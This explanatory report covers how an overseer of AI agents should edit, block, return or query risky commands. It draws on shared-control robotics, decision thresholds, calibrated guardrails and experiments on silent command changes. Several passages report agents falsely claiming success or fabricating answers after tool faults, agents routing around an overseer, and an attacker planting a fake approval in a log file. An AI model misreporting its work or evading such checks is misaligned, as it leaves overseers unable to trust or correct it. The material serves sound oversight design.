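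| Blend a wheelchair's steering | Within moments | Steer back, if the chair hasn't hit anything |
| Blend an order for paper | When the delivery arrives | Order 40 more boxes |

Sparing the backups is technically one of the easiest mistakes to fix, since it takes one more command, but the delay causes harm. A wrong block can also cause a missed deadline if nobody reads the agent's report in time, but the agent will at least have reported that the task isn't finished.

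An automatic check at the end of the task may not catch a wrong edit. If the overseer bases the check on its own estimate of the goal, it will test whether the disk has more free space, and the edited command will pass. Checking against the administrator's words works better here, because "Clear out the archive folder" implies that the folder should be empty, and listing its contents would show that it isn't.

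The overseer can also report the change directly to the administrator: "The logs were deleted, but the backups were kept because no other copies exist." This makes a wrong edit about as easy to notice as a wrong block. Telling only the agent is less reliable because the agent may leave the change out of its summary, as the captain of the earlier Lion Air flight left the cutout switches out of the flight's report.

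### Fighting a correction

A person steering a machine can often work around its mistakes. Aronson and Short (2024) had people steer a ball on a computer screen to pop bubbles, with varying kinds of assistance. Participants noticed when the assistance changed and adapted their steering to score as many points as possible.

With linear blending, it is possible to calculate how hard a person has to fight. Rearranging the rule gives

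required input = (desired movement − α × machine's command) / (1 − α)

Suppose a wheelchair user wants to turn 10 degrees left, but the machine has the wrong goal and steers 10 degrees right.

| Machine's weight (α) | Steering the user needs to turn 10° left |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10° left |
| 0.25 | About 17° left |
| 0.5 | 30° left |
| 0.8 | 90° left |
| 1 | No input is enough |

When the machine's weight is 0.25, the user can easily compensate. At 0.8, the user may need a larger angle than the joystick can command, unless the machine reduces its weight when the user resists. This helps explain why Dragan and Srinivasa's participants coped better with timid help when the robot was wrong.

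To counteract the overseer's error, a person must notice it, have time to respond, and have a control that works against it. The Lion Air pilots felt every nose-down movement and for a while could reverse it, but they didn't know the cause, and each reversal only delayed the next nose-down movement.

An administrator who has given an agent a task and gone to lunch can't do any of this. They don't see the edited command, which may finish in less than a second. Their only input is the original instruction, which they can't clarify when the overseer misreads it.

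The agent could still push back in the administrator's place. If it notices that the backups remain, it can propose deleting them again. But persistence alone is weak evidence of what the administrator wants, since a mistaken agent, or one under an attacker's influence, might be just as persistent. The agent can help by pointing to evidence the overseer can check, such as a message from the administrator about the settlement.

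Otherwise the overseer has to get the missing information from the administrator. It could delete the logs, which fits both goals, then hold the rest of the command and ask whether to delete the backups too. The administrator can answer in one word, and because the deadline is at the end of the month, the overseer can wait until the administrator is back from lunch.

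## How sure the overseer must be

If an overseer asked the administrator about every edit, the administrator might as well do the work. The overseer therefore needs a rule for when it is sure enough to act without asking. The rule depends on how much harm a mistake would do and on the overseer's other options.

### Editing or blocking

In the full-disk example, suppose the overseer is deciding whether to change the agent's command so that it deletes only the logs. Four quantities matter:

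- *V* is the value of completing the task.
- *L* is the loss from a wrong edit.
- *D* is the cost of stopping.
- *q* is the probability that the edit fits the administrator's intent.

An edit gains *V* if it is right and loses *L* if it is wrong, while a block costs *D* either way:

value of editing = *q* × *V* − (1 − *q*) × *L*

value of blocking = −*D*

Editing is therefore better than blocking when

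*q* > (*L* − *D*) / (*V* + *L*)

All values and losses in this section are illustrative and in arbitrary units. Let *V* be 10 and *D* be 2, because the disk has a week's space left. Let *L* be 40, because nobody can recover the logs if the administrator turns out to need them. The threshold is then 38/50, or 0.76. If the company keeps a second copy of the logs, *L* might be only 10, mostly for the time spent restoring them. The threshold then falls to 0.40, so the overseer should prefer the edit to a block even if the edit is somewhat more likely to be wrong than right.

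If the disk will be full in ten minutes and the resulting crash would mean a loss of 50, the threshold is negative. When blocking would lose at least as much as a wrong edit, editing is better than blocking however unsure the overseer is, except that the two tie if the losses are equal and the edit is certain to be wrong. This compares editing only with blocking, and emptying the temporary-files folder might be better than either.

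*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) derives a threshold of this kind for LookOut, a program that read a user's email and could open the calendar and draft an appointment. It used the text of each message to estimate how likely the user was to want this. Horvitz's version has four values, because doing nothing may be worse when the user wanted help than when they didn't. The values also change with the situation. An unwanted calendar window is more annoying to someone absorbed in other work, which raises the threshold. A user in a hurry loses more if the program does nothing, which lowers it.

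### Returning the command or asking

Blocking is often not the best alternative to an edit. Suppose that when the overseer returns a command for revision, the agent goes on to complete the task safely 70% of the time. In 25% of cases the overseer ends up blocking the task, and in 5% a harmful command slips through at a loss of 40. The extra round costs 1 in delay. Returning the command is then worth

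0.70 × 10 − 0.25 × 2 − 0.05 × 40 − 1 = 3.5

The 70% figure is close to the completion rate in the TRIAD tests with attacks in tool results, but the other figures are invented. An edit has to be right at least 87% of the time to match the value of returning the command. If it is right 80% of the time, editing is better than blocking, but the overseer should still return the command.

The overseer can also put a yes-or-no question to the administrator, such as "Delete only the logs?" Suppose the interruption costs 3. If the answer is yes, the edit runs, and if it is no, the overseer blocks the command. The value of asking is

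*q* × 10 − (1 − *q*) × 2 − 3

| Chance that the edit is right | Edit | Ask | Return | Block | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −15.0 | 1.0 | 3.5 | −2.0 | Return |
| 76% | −2.0 | 4.1 | 3.5 | −2.0 | Ask |
| 87% | 3.5 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −2.0 | Ask |
| 95% | 7.5 | 6.4 | 3.5 | −2.0 | Edit |

With these numbers, returning the command is best up to about 71%, asking is best from there to about 92%, and editing is best above that. Horvitz found a similar pattern, with one threshold between doing nothing and asking and another between asking and acting.

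If the penalty for a wrong edit is only 10, asking is never the best option. In that case, the overseer should return the command if *q* is below 75% and edit it otherwise. Asking is also never the best option if the administrator is asleep and waking them carries a penalty of 10. An open question, such as "Why do you want the folder cleared?", takes longer to answer, but it can save the task when the proposed edit is wrong.

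Decision theorists call the expected gain from an answer its value of information. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, built an agent that estimates this gain for each question and asks only if it outweighs the burden on the user. Their tests included guessing an animal, where a correct guess was worth 1 point, and diagnosing a patient, where a correct diagnosis was worth 10. An agent that is equally unsure in both cases has more reason to ask about the patient. Agents usually keep asking until the model's confidence passes a fixed threshold, which designers have to retune for each task. The new agent did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

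*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) also covers cases where the user can correct the assistant afterwards. When corrections were easy, the system often found that a question added nothing. In a household planning test without corrections, it satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and it needed only about a fifth as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions the more they reasoned. Language models played the users in these tests, so the burden of interrupting a real person is still a guess.

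### Where the probability comes from

All these calculations treat *q* as known, but an overseer has to estimate it. An edit fits the principal's intent only if the overseer has correctly identified the principal's goal and the edit achieves it. If the overseer is 95% sure of the goal and 90% sure that the edit will work as expected, *q* is about 86%. In the first example, that is high enough for editing to beat blocking, but not to beat returning the command.

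*A General Arbitration Model for Robust Human-Robot Shared Control* (Li, Bowman and Zhang, 2020) used such a product to set a robot's share of control. Ten people steered a robot arm holding a screwdriver towards a set of bolts. The researchers made the robot pursue the wrong bolt for the first 5 or 10 seconds and aim 1 or 3 centimetres off target. As the arm approached a bolt, the robot became more confident that it had the right one but less confident that it could hit it. The product therefore gave the robot the most control in the middle of the movement.

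This rule had the highest success rate in 370 trials. A rule that gave the robot steadily more control near the target did worst, with a success rate as low as 37% in two of the four settings. It kept pulling the arm to a spot just beside the bolt.

The estimate of the goal is least reliable when the true goal isn't on the overseer's list. In the earlier example with the green, purple and red goals, the assistant was 99% sure of green because it compared green only with purple. An overseer that used that 99% as *q* would readily edit the action.

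Zurek and colleagues avoid this by calculating a separate confidence score for each goal:

β = *n* × *k* / (2 × excess cost)

Here *n* is the number of time steps so far and *k* is the number of directions in which the robot can move. The excess cost is how much worse the person's path is than the best path to that goal. The formula allows for more excess as time passes, because even someone heading for a known goal strays a little at every step. The robot's share of control depends on the score for the most likely goal:

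α = 1 − 1/β if β is above 1, and 0 otherwise

After 10 steps in three dimensions, an excess cost of 5 gives a score of 3, and the robot gets two thirds of the control. An excess of 15 gives a score of 1, and the robot gets none.

Zurek and colleagues tested this on a path that led straight to a goal the robot didn't know. A rule based on the relative probabilities of the known goals soon gave the robot full control, while the confidence score left the person in full control. But in their 11-person study, described in the previous section, participants rated every method poorly on the unfamiliar tasks until the robot had learned those tasks from demonstrations.

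If the fit is poor, an overseer of software has no trustworthy value of *q* to put into the rule, so it should ask or return the command.

### Help that suits every goal

Sometimes the overseer doesn't need to know the goal, because its action is better whatever the person wants. *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (McMahan, Peng and colleagues, 2024) bases a rule called interventional assistance on this idea. A person steers, and a computer copilot suggests an alternative at each step. The copilot's action replaces the person's only if it has a higher expected value for every possible goal.

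To check this, the system assigns +1 to each goal that the copilot's action serves better and −1 to each that it serves worse, then takes the average. The copilot intervenes only if the average is exactly 1. With nine possible landing sites, an action that is better for eight and worse for one scores 7/9, so the person keeps control.

Eight people tried the system in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. They played 90 rounds in each of three modes without being told which was which. In the constant-help mode, the copilot adjusted every command.

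| Outcome | No help | Constant help | Interventional assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landed on target | 14.0% | 68.2% | 91.7% |
| Crashed | 85.8% | 3.6% | 8.2% |
| Landed elsewhere | 0.2% | 14.4% | 0.0% |
| Ran out of time | 0.0% | 13.8% | 0.1% |

Constant help prevented more crashes than interventional assistance, but it often took people to the wrong place or kept them from landing at all. Which mode is better depends on how bad a crash is. If a landing on target earns 10 points, a crash loses 40 and any other failure loses 2, interventional assistance scores about 5.9 points per round and constant help about 4.8. Constant help would score higher if a crash lost more than about 63 points. Participants found interventional assistance easier to use than constant help and felt more in control.

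The rule needs reliable estimates of how good each action is for each goal. McMahan and colleagues got these from an expert program they had trained in the simulator. The rule also gives every goal a veto, however unlikely the goal is, and they suggest future versions could drop the unlikely ones. In a simulated reaching task, the rule still helped an erratic pilot when the researchers replaced the real goals with made-up ones, so an exact list of goals may not be essential.

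On the company's server, an overseer could safely use this rule for some edits. If the agent's command would delete the archive and also part of the operating system, sparing the operating system is better whatever the administrator wants done with the archive. But sparing the backups is better if the administrator wants disk space and worse if the company has to erase its customer records.

In that case, interventional assistance would let the original command run, because its default is to leave the person in control. That makes sense in a game where the person can correct course a moment later. If an agent is about to delete the only backups, its overseer should instead hold the command, then ask about it or return it.

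### Calibrated guardrails

Probabilities can also come from the overseer's own record. Calibration means testing the overseer on cases with known answers and adjusting it until its error rate meets a target.

*Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for calibrating guardrails that consist of a general language model and written instructions. Such a guardrail outputs only "block" or "allow", so it has no numerical threshold to adjust, and the method changes the instructions instead. The user sets a limit on the share of attacks that the guardrail may miss, and the method searches for the instructions that block the fewest harmless requests within that limit.

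A low error rate in a small test can be luck, so the method calculates how high the true rate could plausibly be. Suppose the user wants to be 90% sure that the guardrail misses no more than 10% of attacks. A single set of instructions qualifies if it catches all 22 attacks in a test, because a set that missed 10% of attacks would have less than a 10% chance of catching all 22. With 20 candidate sets, it is more likely that at least one will pass by luck, so each would have to catch all 51 attacks in a larger test.

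The table shows results for GPT-5.4-mini as the guardrail on BIPIA, a set of texts containing instructions hidden by attackers. The calibrated versions come from a method that uses the test results to rewrite the guardrail's instructions.

| Limit on missed attacks | Attacks missed | Harmless texts allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None (original instructions) | 38% | 93% |
| 30% | 18% | 89% |
| 20% | 14% | 85% |
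| 10% | 1% | 78% |

The missed-attack rate stayed within the limit in every test where the method could certify a guardrail. However, the guarantee holds only if future attacks resemble the test attacks, and it doesn't cover attackers who adapt to the guardrail. It also doesn't limit how many harmless requests the guardrail blocks. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) controls such false alarms in email screening. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the classifier, the method cut false alarms from 4.0% to 0.8% of legitimate emails, but the share of bad emails it caught fell from 93.8% to 87.5%.

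Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, apply calibration to individual actions by agents that operate a phone. One model gives each proposed action a risk score, and the action runs only if the score is below a threshold. A second model handles the rest by asking the user to confirm, telling the agent to reconsider, or aborting. To set the threshold, the system uses a set of actions that people or programs have labelled as harmful or harmless, and picks the highest threshold for which

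(harmful actions allowed + 1) / (all actions + 1) ≤ limit

With 1,075 labelled actions and a limit of 5%, the threshold may let through at most 52 harmful ones. The limit applies to all proposed actions, including those the overseer stops. If it stops half of them, up to 10% of the actions that run could be harmful.

On 150 risky phone tasks, the system chose the right response 79.8% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the underlying agent alone. But its rate of harmful actions was slightly higher, at 4.4% compared with 3.6%. The test tasks came from a different source than the calibration data, so the guarantee didn't strictly apply to them.

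None of these guarantees shows that an edit matches the principal's intent. A limit on missed attacks doesn't measure how often the overseer makes the right change after noticing an attack, so a guardrail could catch 99% of attacks and have a *q* of 50%. The legal-settlement example involves no attack, and an overseer that spares the backups still gets the task wrong.

The overseer's developers could use the same statistical method to estimate *q* directly. They would take a random sample of the overseer's edits and ask the principals whether each edit was what they wanted. If the principals approved all 17 edits in a sample, the developers could be 90% sure that at least 87% of such edits are right, the level needed to match a return in the first example. The figure would apply only to edits like those in the sample.

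### What the rule leaves out

The rule applies to one decision at a time, but a long task may involve many. If an overseer makes 20 edits and each has an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 36%. To be 87% sure that all 20 are right, the overseer would need to be about 99.3% sure of each one. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) addresses this problem by calibrating a robot's failure alarm on the highest risk score in each complete run, so the limit on false alarms applies to the run as a whole.

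The value of a question also changes during a task. Asking about the backups is useful before the agent deletes them and nearly useless afterwards. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) points out that existing theories predict these timing effects but provide no measurements of them.

A single value of *q* can also hide differences between people. *Passable for Whom?* (2026) describes a system that tells people whether they can get past an obstacle on a sidewalk. Its calibration limits only the average rate of wrong advice across users, so the advice can be wrong much more often for a particular person. An overseer whose edits suit 95% of administrators may likewise be wrong most of the time for one who works under unusual legal rules.

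Finally, the figures for returning a command assume that the overseer catches most of the agent's mistakes. Suppose 20% of the agent's revised commands are harmful and the overseer normally stops three quarters of them, which leaves the 5% in the earlier calculation. Now suppose the agent and the overseer both rely on the same outdated inventory, which lists a second copy of the backups, and the overseer misses every one of these mistakes. The harmful share rises to 20% and the blocked share falls from 25% to 10%:

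0.70 × 10 − 0.10 × 2 − 0.20 × 40 − 1 = −2.2

Returning the command is now slightly worse than blocking it. The overseer would find nothing unusual in the agent's revised command, because it would agree with all the information the overseer has. The overseer could find the mistake only by using a source the agent didn't, for example by trying to open the second copy.

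## Whether people and agents can predict the intervention

An intervention can be safe and match what the principal wants, yet still cause trouble if the person or agent being overseen doesn't expect it. A driver who feels the wheel turn may wrench it back. An agent that doesn't realize its command was changed may choose its next commands as if the original had run.

Predicting an overseer means knowing when it will act, what it will do, and how the whole system will behave as a result. Some overseers from earlier sections are predictable in one of these ways but not in another.

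| Overseer | When will it act? | What will it do? | What will happen overall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The script that denies any command containing `rm -rf` | Easy to predict | Easy | Hard, because the agent may delete the folder another way |
| Auto GCAS on the F-16 | Hard to predict to the second | Easy, because it always levels the wings and pulls up | Easy |
| A blend whose weight keeps changing | Easy, because it acts all the time | Hard | Hard |
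| An overseer that edits commands to fit its guess at the principal's goal | Hard | Hard | Hard |

### Automation surprise

Aviation researchers have studied failed predictions of this kind for decades. In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, Sarter and Woods (1993) collected their studies of how pilots use and understand the flight management system, a computer that guides an airliner along its route. Researchers now call it an automation surprise when the automation does something the crew didn't expect, or fails to do something they did expect.

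The surprise usually has an earlier cause, such as a mistaken belief about the computer's mode. Suppose a pilot enters a 3 to set a descent angle of 3 degrees, but the computer is in a mode where 3 means 3,000 feet per minute. The computer works correctly, and nobody notices the mistake until the aircraft descends several times as fast as planned.

The Lion Air pilots had a similar gap in their knowledge. They had good reason to expect that pulling back on the column would stop MCAS, but it did not.

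### Gentle and abrupt filters on a racetrack

Drivers may find an overseer easier to work with if it changes their input gradually. Oh and colleagues tested this with 83 people, who drove a BMW around the Silverstone circuit in a simulator and tried to overtake a slower car. The simulator had a real steering wheel and pedals, but its seat didn't move.

Twenty-nine people drove with minimal modification, 29 with last-resort switching and 25 with no filter. The groups had similar driving experience. Everyone drove for 5 minutes without help, then 10 minutes with their group's filter (if any), then 5 more minutes without help. Before the middle session, the researchers told all participants only that they might receive AI assistance. This let the researchers check whether just believing an assistant was present had an effect.

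Both filters used the same neural network to assess danger, so they differed only in how they intervened. Both showed arrows on the screen whenever they changed the driver's input. Horizontal arrows showed changes in steering, vertical arrows showed changes in throttle or brake, and longer arrows meant bigger changes. The researchers left out sounds because these could distract a driver at high speed.

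Minimal modification intervened more often than last-resort switching (30.3% of driving time versus 19.7%), but its changes were smaller, averaging 0.184 versus 0.305. This measure combines steering, throttle and brake, each on a scale from −1 to 1, so the averages correspond to about 9% and 15% of one control's full range.

| Measure | Minimal modification compared with last-resort switching | Minimal modification compared with no filter |
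|---|---|---|
| Failures (leaving the track or colliding) | No significant difference | Significantly fewer |
| Felt control | Significantly higher | No significant difference |
| Felt smoothness | Significantly higher | No significant difference |
| Satisfaction | Significantly higher | Significantly higher |

With minimal modification, the car still does roughly what the driver asks. A driver who turns left too sharply gets a gentler left turn. Last-resort switching takes over at the edge of a safe set that the driver can't see, and then ignores the driver's input. In the earlier example of the vehicle and the wall, minimal modification would also slow the car gradually, which would warn the driver that more braking may follow. Last-resort switching would give no warning.

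The researchers had an automated driver test ten settings of the minimal-modification filter. Stricter settings, which make the filter start correcting the driver earlier, made the ride smoother but changed the driver's input more.

The evidence on predictability itself is weaker. Drivers rated last-resort switching as significantly less predictable than unassisted driving. However, the unassisted group was rating a nonexistent assistant, which is easy to predict because it never acts. The study found no significant difference in predictability between the two filters.

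The questionnaire was also an unreliable measure of predictability. Drivers answered whether the assistant's actions were predictable and whether those actions sometimes surprised them. If both questions measured the same thing, people who said yes to the first should mostly have said no to the second. The answers were barely consistent (Cronbach's alpha was 0.175, and researchers usually want at least 0.7). One possible reason is that a driver can know exactly what a filter will do and still be startled when it does it.

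The study also cannot show how much the arrows helped, because both filter groups had them. The arrows appeared during an intervention, so they could explain it but gave no advance warning.

Oh and colleagues also warn that drivers may come to rely too much on a filter. The unassisted group's lap times kept improving over the three sessions. Both filter groups were fastest in the middle session, then slowed down once they lost the filter and finished slightly behind the unassisted group. These differences were not statistically significant, and ten minutes is a short time to form a habit. If the effect is real, it is similar to what happens when robots train behind a filter and crash without it.

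### The feeling of being in control

In psychology, the sense of agency is a person's feeling that their actions cause what happens. According to one leading theory, the comparator model, people compare the result they expected from an action with the result they get, and a noticeable mismatch weakens the feeling.

In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025), 24 people used a joystick to steer a robot arm towards objects. The arm's direction was a linear blend of the person's and the robot's. The joystick set the speed, so the arm stopped if the person let go, even when the robot fully controlled the direction.

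The more weight the robot had in controlling the arm, the less people felt in control, but the shorter the arm's path became. Some people still felt reasonably in control when the robot's weight was high. The researchers suggest that a machine could estimate part of this sense of control during a task from the angle between the person's command and the executed one.

Suppose a wheelchair user steers 10 degrees left and the machine steers 10 degrees right. If the machine's input has a weight of 0.8 and the user's has 0.2, the chair goes 6 degrees right, which differs from the user's steering by 16 degrees. If the machine also steers 10 degrees left, the difference is zero at any weight. This may be why users can keep their sense of agency when a strong assistant agrees with them.

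Collier and colleagues also tested whether people notice how much assistance they are getting. Participants grasped an object twice, with the robot's weight hidden, and judged which attempt had more assistance. Most could tell when the weights differed by 0.2 or more, but at a difference of 0.1 most thought the assistance was equal. An overseer could probably take a little more control without most users noticing, so a person who feels in control may not know who is steering.

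Participants could later set the weight with a dial. The average weight was at or near 0.5 in about 54% of trials and near 1 in about 20%. The dial started at 0.5, which may have influenced the choice, and in two thirds of trials participants did not move it after the task began. The researchers also point out that people with disabilities may experience agency differently from these participants.

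### Steering people who are willing to change

Sometimes a machine has a better plan for a task that the person doesn't know about. If the machine follows the person, it stays predictable, but the better plan goes unused. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017) built a robot arm that steers toward its own plan only with people who seem willing to adopt it.

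The arm had to clear two bottles from a table. The researchers asked each participant which bottle they wanted to take first, then made the other one the better choice, as if the participant's choice were too heavy. The robot estimated the person's current goal and their adaptability, which is the probability that they would switch to the robot's goal after seeing it move towards that goal. If the person kept pushing towards their own bottle, the robot lowered its estimate of their adaptability.

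The robot earned 11 points for reaching the better bottle and 10 for reaching the other. It lost 0.32 points for each step in which it visibly pursued a different goal from the person's. Ignoring smaller details of the calculation, insisting on the better bottle was therefore worthwhile if the disagreement lasted up to three steps, which lost the robot 0.96 points, but not if it lasted four, which lost more than the 1 point at stake.

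Fifty-one people each worked with one of three robots, doing the task three times.

| Robot | Task performance | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the better bottle | Best | Lowest |
| Insists only if the person seems adaptable | Middle | 3.94 out of 5 |
| Always follows the person | Worst | Not significantly different from the adaptive robot |

With the adaptive robot, 9 of 16 people were steering towards the better bottle by the last trial. Only 2 of the 17 people whose robot followed them ever changed bottles. According to *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), an overview of this research, the approach also improved performance when a person and a robot carried a table together or had to pass each other, with similar levels of trust.

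The trust result is hard to interpret because the researchers told people with the adaptive robot and the obedient one that the robot had "a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs. They don't report giving this warning to people whose robot always followed its own plan, so surprise may explain some of that robot's low score. The robot was also certain to be right about which bottle was better. If it had been wrong, it would have led the most cooperative people to the worse one.

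### What an agent believes after a silent edit

A person steering a robot arm can see where it goes, but a language-model agent has only the text in its context, which normally contains the command it wrote and the resulting output. If the overseer changes the command without telling the agent, the agent plans its next steps from an incorrect record of what it did.

In the full-disk example, the archive takes up 100 gigabytes, including 80 gigabytes of logs. Suppose the agent proposes `rm -rf archive` and the overseer runs `rm -rf archive/logs` instead. The modified command prints nothing, just as the original would have.

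| The agent's belief | The truth | What may happen next |
|---|---|---|
| The disk has 100 gigabytes free | It has 80 | The agent starts an import that needs 90, and the disk fills up again |
| The archive folder is gone | It still exists | The agent tries to create a new folder called "archive", gets an error, and decides that its deletion failed |
| Nothing protects the folder | The overseer protects the backups | The agent tries a different deletion command, which the overseer may not recognise |

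The last row is the most dangerous because an agent that thinks its command malfunctioned has a reason to look for one that works, and may get past the overseer without intending to evade it. If the agent knew about the backups, it would have a reason to leave them alone.

An overseer can also change the agent's record of its own command. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes a "modify" operation that returns the changed action to the agent as if it had been the original. On the server, the agent's history would then show `rm -rf archive/logs`. The agent would know the backups still exist, but not that someone had spared them on purpose. It might conclude that it had forgotten them and delete them next.

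An unannounced change does less harm if the later steps work equally well with the changed value. In the example given for "modify", the overseer replaces a sensitive identifier with a stand-in, and the agent uses the stand-in from then on. Anthropic's *Intercept and control agent behavior with hooks* explains how developers can attach code that changes a tool's input, for example to redirect a file path. Redirecting a file is riskier because the agent may look for it in the original location. If the code puts the agent's report in another folder, the agent may find nothing in the first folder and write the report again.

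### Experiments with mismatched results

The closest experiments concern accidental changes to commands, which put the agent in much the same position as a silent edit. An agent's command passes through several layers of software before it runs, and any of them can alter it, for instance by dropping quotation marks. In *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 47,828 commands from developers' sessions on Windows. Among those that contained code, escape sequences or long text, Claude Code's Bash tool changed 12.0%. When the change affected backslashes, the wrong action ran without a reported error 80.7% of the time.

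In one test, 13 models had to save a change to a program along with a message that contained quotation marks. Every model wrote a correct command, but the software then altered it. Only 1 of 39 runs saved the intended message, and in 19 the agent wrongly reported success. In a larger set of tasks, agents reported 665 of 949 failed runs as completed.

When an altered command produced an error, the agents rewrote their own correct commands because the error message referred to the text they had written. If an overseer edits commands silently, an agent could likewise learn to avoid a command that did not cause the error.

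Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested the reverse case, in which the action runs correctly but the agent receives a false result. Six models did 24 multi-step tasks in 1,920 trials, most of which included one fault. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error, and in 58.8% of trials where the tool returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number off by 20% to 60%. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where the tool worked properly, so some apparent detections were probably false alarms.

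Telling two of the models to check every result made no significant difference. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, noticed 9.3 percentage points fewer faults than ordinary models from the same families. Newer models may do better, but even a careful agent would have to inspect the disk to detect a silent edit to `rm`, because the original and edited commands both print nothing.

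Other software can also change a request without reporting an error. *SilentProbe* (Ye and Dang, 2026) gives the example of a search for vice-presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees. The search returned 28,417 people when the range was written as "51,200", but 160,884 when it was written as "51-200", the same number as with no range. The service had ignored the part it couldn't read and still reported success. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), between 6% and 26% of runs with a tool fault ended in a confident but made-up answer. The agents accepted the bad data when they first saw it, before trying anything else.

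Warnings don't always help agents. Yang and colleagues showed two models each command as sent and as received, and named the layer that had changed it. The models still solved at most 12 of 135 multi-step tasks, not significantly more than without this information. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) reports a similar result for services that ignore part of a request. Attaching warnings to suspicious results left the share of wrong answers close to the unguarded agent's 74.0%.

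These cases are harder for an agent than an overseer's edit. The agents needed the original command to work, and in the test by Yang and colleagues, any new command had to pass through the same faulty software. After an edit that spares the backups, the agent only has to adjust its plan. A notice could therefore help more after an edit, but these experiments don't test that.

### What a notice should contain

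For the disk, a useful notice might read:

> You proposed deleting `archive`. The overseer deleted only `archive/logs`, because `archive` holds the only backups of the customer database. The disk now has 80 GB free. If the task requires deleting the backups, ask the administrator.

The first two sentences correct the agent's belief about what ran and give it a reason to leave the backups alone. The reason matters because agents in tests by Mou and colleagues did much better when they got an explanation than when they got only a safety rating.

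The figure for free space should be read from the disk, not calculated from what the edit ought to have freed, because a running program may still hold some of the deleted logs open, and their space isn't available until it closes them. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) recommends a similar check when an agent doesn't know whether an action took effect. Its software checks the actual state before letting the agent retry, which prevents duplicates such as a second payment.

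The last sentence gives the agent a legitimate way to continue. Without it, an agent that does need to delete the backups, as in the legal-settlement example, can only give up or look for a way around the overseer.

The agent must also be able to tell that the notice is genuine. An attacker could write "the overseer has approved deleting the backups" in a log file and hope the agent reads it. Developers should therefore deliver notices through a channel that text from tools and files can't enter.

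The administrator also needs this information and may not get it automatically. LangChain labels the messages it creates for rejected calls so that applications can display them differently, but it doesn't label the output of edited calls. An application that relies on those labels would display the result of an edited call like any other.

### What a notice costs

These notices take up little of the agent's context. The example has 36 words, so 20 like it would add 720 words. Intercepting a command can also be fast. The released versions of Yang and colleagues' repair software add between 2 and 396 milliseconds per call. Measuring the result takes longer if the overseer has to count millions of files or test a backup.

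After an edit, the agent may reconsider its whole plan or propose the original command again, which can take more time. In the TRIAD tests with Qwen3-32B, an average step took 7 seconds, so one extra step after each of 20 edits would add more than two minutes. An agent under an attacker's influence could also learn from a detailed reason what the overseer looks for. The overseer can limit this by naming what it protected without listing its detection rules.

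For people, the main limit is attention. The racing filter could show arrows for nearly a third of the session because a driver can read an arrow at a glance, but an administrator who got a message about every edit would soon stop reading them. Routine edits can go into the report at the end of the task, while a change that might defeat the task's purpose, such as sparing the backups, justifies an immediate question.

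If an edit will force the agent to replan anyway, the overseer may as well return the command for the agent to rewrite. This takes about as long, and the agent knows what ran because it wrote the command itself. An edit with a notice works better when later steps barely depend on the change, as when the overseer reduces a file's permissions from 777 to 755 and the agent only needs to read the file.

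## Who is responsible for a modified action

After an edit, the agent's history may contain a command that never ran. This can mislead the agent during the task and, later, anyone trying to establish who was responsible for the result.

Suppose the agent in the full-disk example proposed deleting the whole archive, the overseer changed the command to delete only the logs, and a year later an auditor asks for those logs. Responsibility for the missing logs involves three separate questions. Causal responsibility concerns whose action made a difference to the outcome. Moral blame also depends on what the person knew and could have done. Legal liability determines who has to pay, which may be a company that did nothing careless. In *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility*, George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023) describe causal responsibility as a prerequisite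 for the other forms, including blame.

Whether the overseer's edit caused the loss of the logs depends on the alternative it is compared with. Blocking the command would have saved the logs, while allowing it unchanged would have destroyed both the logs and the backups. Which comparison is fair depends on what the overseer was supposed to do.

When the overseer is a program, any blame or liability falls on the people and companies that built it, configured it or chose to rely on it.

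### What the overseer answers for

| Outcome | Who chose the executed action? | What the overseer has to answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | The agent | Failing to step in |
| Block | Nobody, because nothing ran | The harm from leaving the task undone |
| Edit | The agent and the overseer | The parts it kept and the parts it changed |
| Replace | The overseer | The whole action |
| Return for revision | The agent | Its advice, and its approval of the new command |
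| Blend | Nobody chose exactly this action | The rule for mixing the two choices |

When an overseer blocks an action, it is responsible for an omission. If a disk then fills up and the database crashes, the overseer's developers can reply that the agent was free to propose something safer. They can't say this if the overseer edited the action, because it helped write the command that ran. If the agent was on the wrong server, for example, the agent made the original mistake, but the overseer read the command, changed part of it and passed on the rest.

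A blend can produce an action that neither the agent nor the overseer would have chosen. In the earlier example, an equal blend restarted a server at noon, although both had chosen times outside working hours. The person who decided to average the two times is probably the most responsible.

When the overseer returns a command to the agent for revision, the agent is still formally its author. But if the overseer's feedback contains the exact replacement and the agent copies it, the overseer has contributed about as much as if it had edited the command directly.

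### Blame when either driver can override the other

The best evidence on how people assign blame comes from research on autonomous cars. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues described crashes in which a car with two drivers killed a pedestrian. The main driver drove, while the second driver watched and could override the main driver. In some cars the person was the main driver and the machine the second, and in others the roles were reversed.

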